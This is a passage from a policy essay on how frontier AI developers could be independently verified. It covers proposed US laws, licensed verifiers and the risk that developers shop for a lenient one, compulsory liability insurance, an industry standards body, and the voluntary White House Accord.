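Several American proposals try to keep this arrangement's independence without waiting for detailed standards. Government would define the outcome, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and private verifiers would work out how to test for it. Gillian Hadfield, a member of the California panel, developed this idea, which she called regulatory markets. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), describes the aim as separating the builder, tester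 and standard-setter.

The main federal version began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set the safety outcomes and license the IVOs. An IVO that found a serious problem would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop or penalise the company.

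The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, is its successor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that it would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

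Connecticut has started smaller, with a voluntary pilot programme that allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs. Certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. Virginia has ordered a study of the model.

The companies' own proposals differ on who sets the safety outcomes, the power that matters most here. According to Fathom's comparison, Anthropic would give this power to CAISI, as the June draft would. OpenAI would have CAISI set only the audit method and would let developers hire their own auditors. Anthropic also argues that government should be able to block or deter a model's release if outside assessors find the risk unacceptable, while OpenAI's plan gives government an advisory role. Fathom favours strong verification and judges the plans accordingly, but the difference is real, because under a common audit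 method alone, each company would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Would developers shop for a lenient verifier?

The AI Frontiers essay objects that under these plans developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Strict verifiers would lose customers to lenient ones, so competition would lower the standards it is supposed to improve. S&P's experience with commercial mortgage bonds partly supports this concern.

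Shopping for a verifier can do harm even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five IVOs, the most Connecticut may approve, and each correctly fails a dangerous developer 80% of the time. If the state assigns one of them, the developer passes 20% of the time. If the developer can instead try each in turn without disclosing earlier failures, it is stopped only when all five fail it. Assuming the IVOs make mistakes independently, that happens about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the developer gets certified about 67% of the time.

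In reality, verifiers would probably miss many of the same dangers, so shopping for one would be less rewarding than in this example. The example also suggests a simple remedy: require every IVO to register an assessment with the state before starting it and publish how it ended. Everybody could then see the four failures before the pass.

Supporters of IVOs reply that a licence gives verifiers more to lose. A rating agency that was too generous lost little as long as its customers were happy, but an IVO could lose its right to operate. Fathom adds that Anthropic's proposal includes pooled funding and safeguards against developers who shop for lenient evaluators. It also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than the compulsory kind it wants for catastrophic risks.

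This reply is convincing only insofar as somebody can recognise a lenient verifier. Under the theory of regulatory markets, the state judges private regulators by their results. That is feasible for frequent harms, because a verifier whose clients keep having accidents stands out. But there may be no results to judge for rare catastrophes until it is too late, so the regulator would have to repeat some of the assessments, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. The licence then protects the public only if the licensing agency has enough expert staff to repeat them.

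### Letting insurers do the checking

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. Developers would need cover for the harm their models might do, and insurers would examine them before setting a price. Unlike a verifier, which collects its fee even if it is too lenient, a lenient insurer would have to pay when a model caused harm. Developers could still shop for a cheap policy, but the insurer that sold it would be risking its own capital.

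This would also take much of the amendment power away from the developer. The insurer would write conditions into the contract, such as keeping certain safeguards in place, and a developer that dropped those safeguards could lose its cover. If the law forbade developers to operate without insurance, a developer that lost its cover would have to stop operating, and no regulator would need to order it.

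The proposal is weakest for the largest disasters, where safety frameworks matter most, because an insurer can lose only the sum it has insured. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy covers $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $100 million. The insurer would therefore have reason to spend only up to a tenth of what precautions are worth to the public. A higher compulsory coverage limit would narrow this gap if insurers were willing to sell such policies.

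Insurers also price most risks from past claims, and AI catastrophes have no such record. Insurers might therefore charge too little, or so much that only the richest developers could afford coverage. They also pay for harm only when a court holds the developer liable, and liability will be difficult to prove if nobody can trace an attack to a particular model. Their assessments would be private, so the public would see at most the price.

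Insurance seems better suited to large but survivable harms, such as a cyberattack on a hospital group. Insurers could hire licensed verifiers, who would then have a client with a financial interest in accuracy.

### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. His colleague Owen Larter, who leads the company's work on frontier policy, has argued for "a fluid, dynamic, standards-based approach to governance", according to Fathom. Such a body would have expertise and could update a test in weeks, and no single company could change the rule just before its own release.

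The companies in an industry body could still loosen a rule together. If four of five members find the same requirement expensive, they are likely to agree that it is outdated, and outsiders may find a change they all agreed on more respectable than one made by a single company. Responsible Care was this sort of industry programme, whereas the nuclear industry's institute had the backing of a federal regulator. An industry body's value for AI would depend on who can vote to loosen its rules and whether anyone outside it can punish a member that ignores them.

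### What the White House Accord leaves open

The federal government chose a looser arrangement for the time being. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) presents it as part of a federal preference for industry self-regulation over government oversight.

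*White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Corporate accounting also uses these, but combines them with safeguards that the accord lacks, such as accounting rules that the company did not write and a public board that inspects the auditors.

The accord lets each company decide what its controls should achieve. An external auditor could then confirm that the controls exist and that staff follow them, as auditors already can under ISO/IEC 42001. The accord does not settle how independent the auditor must be, what the auditor may publish, or what a company must do after a bad report. It also does not prevent a company from changing its controls before the auditor arrives.

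Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court, and a signatory that ignored it would break no law. If the signatory also told the public it was complying, it might face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI.
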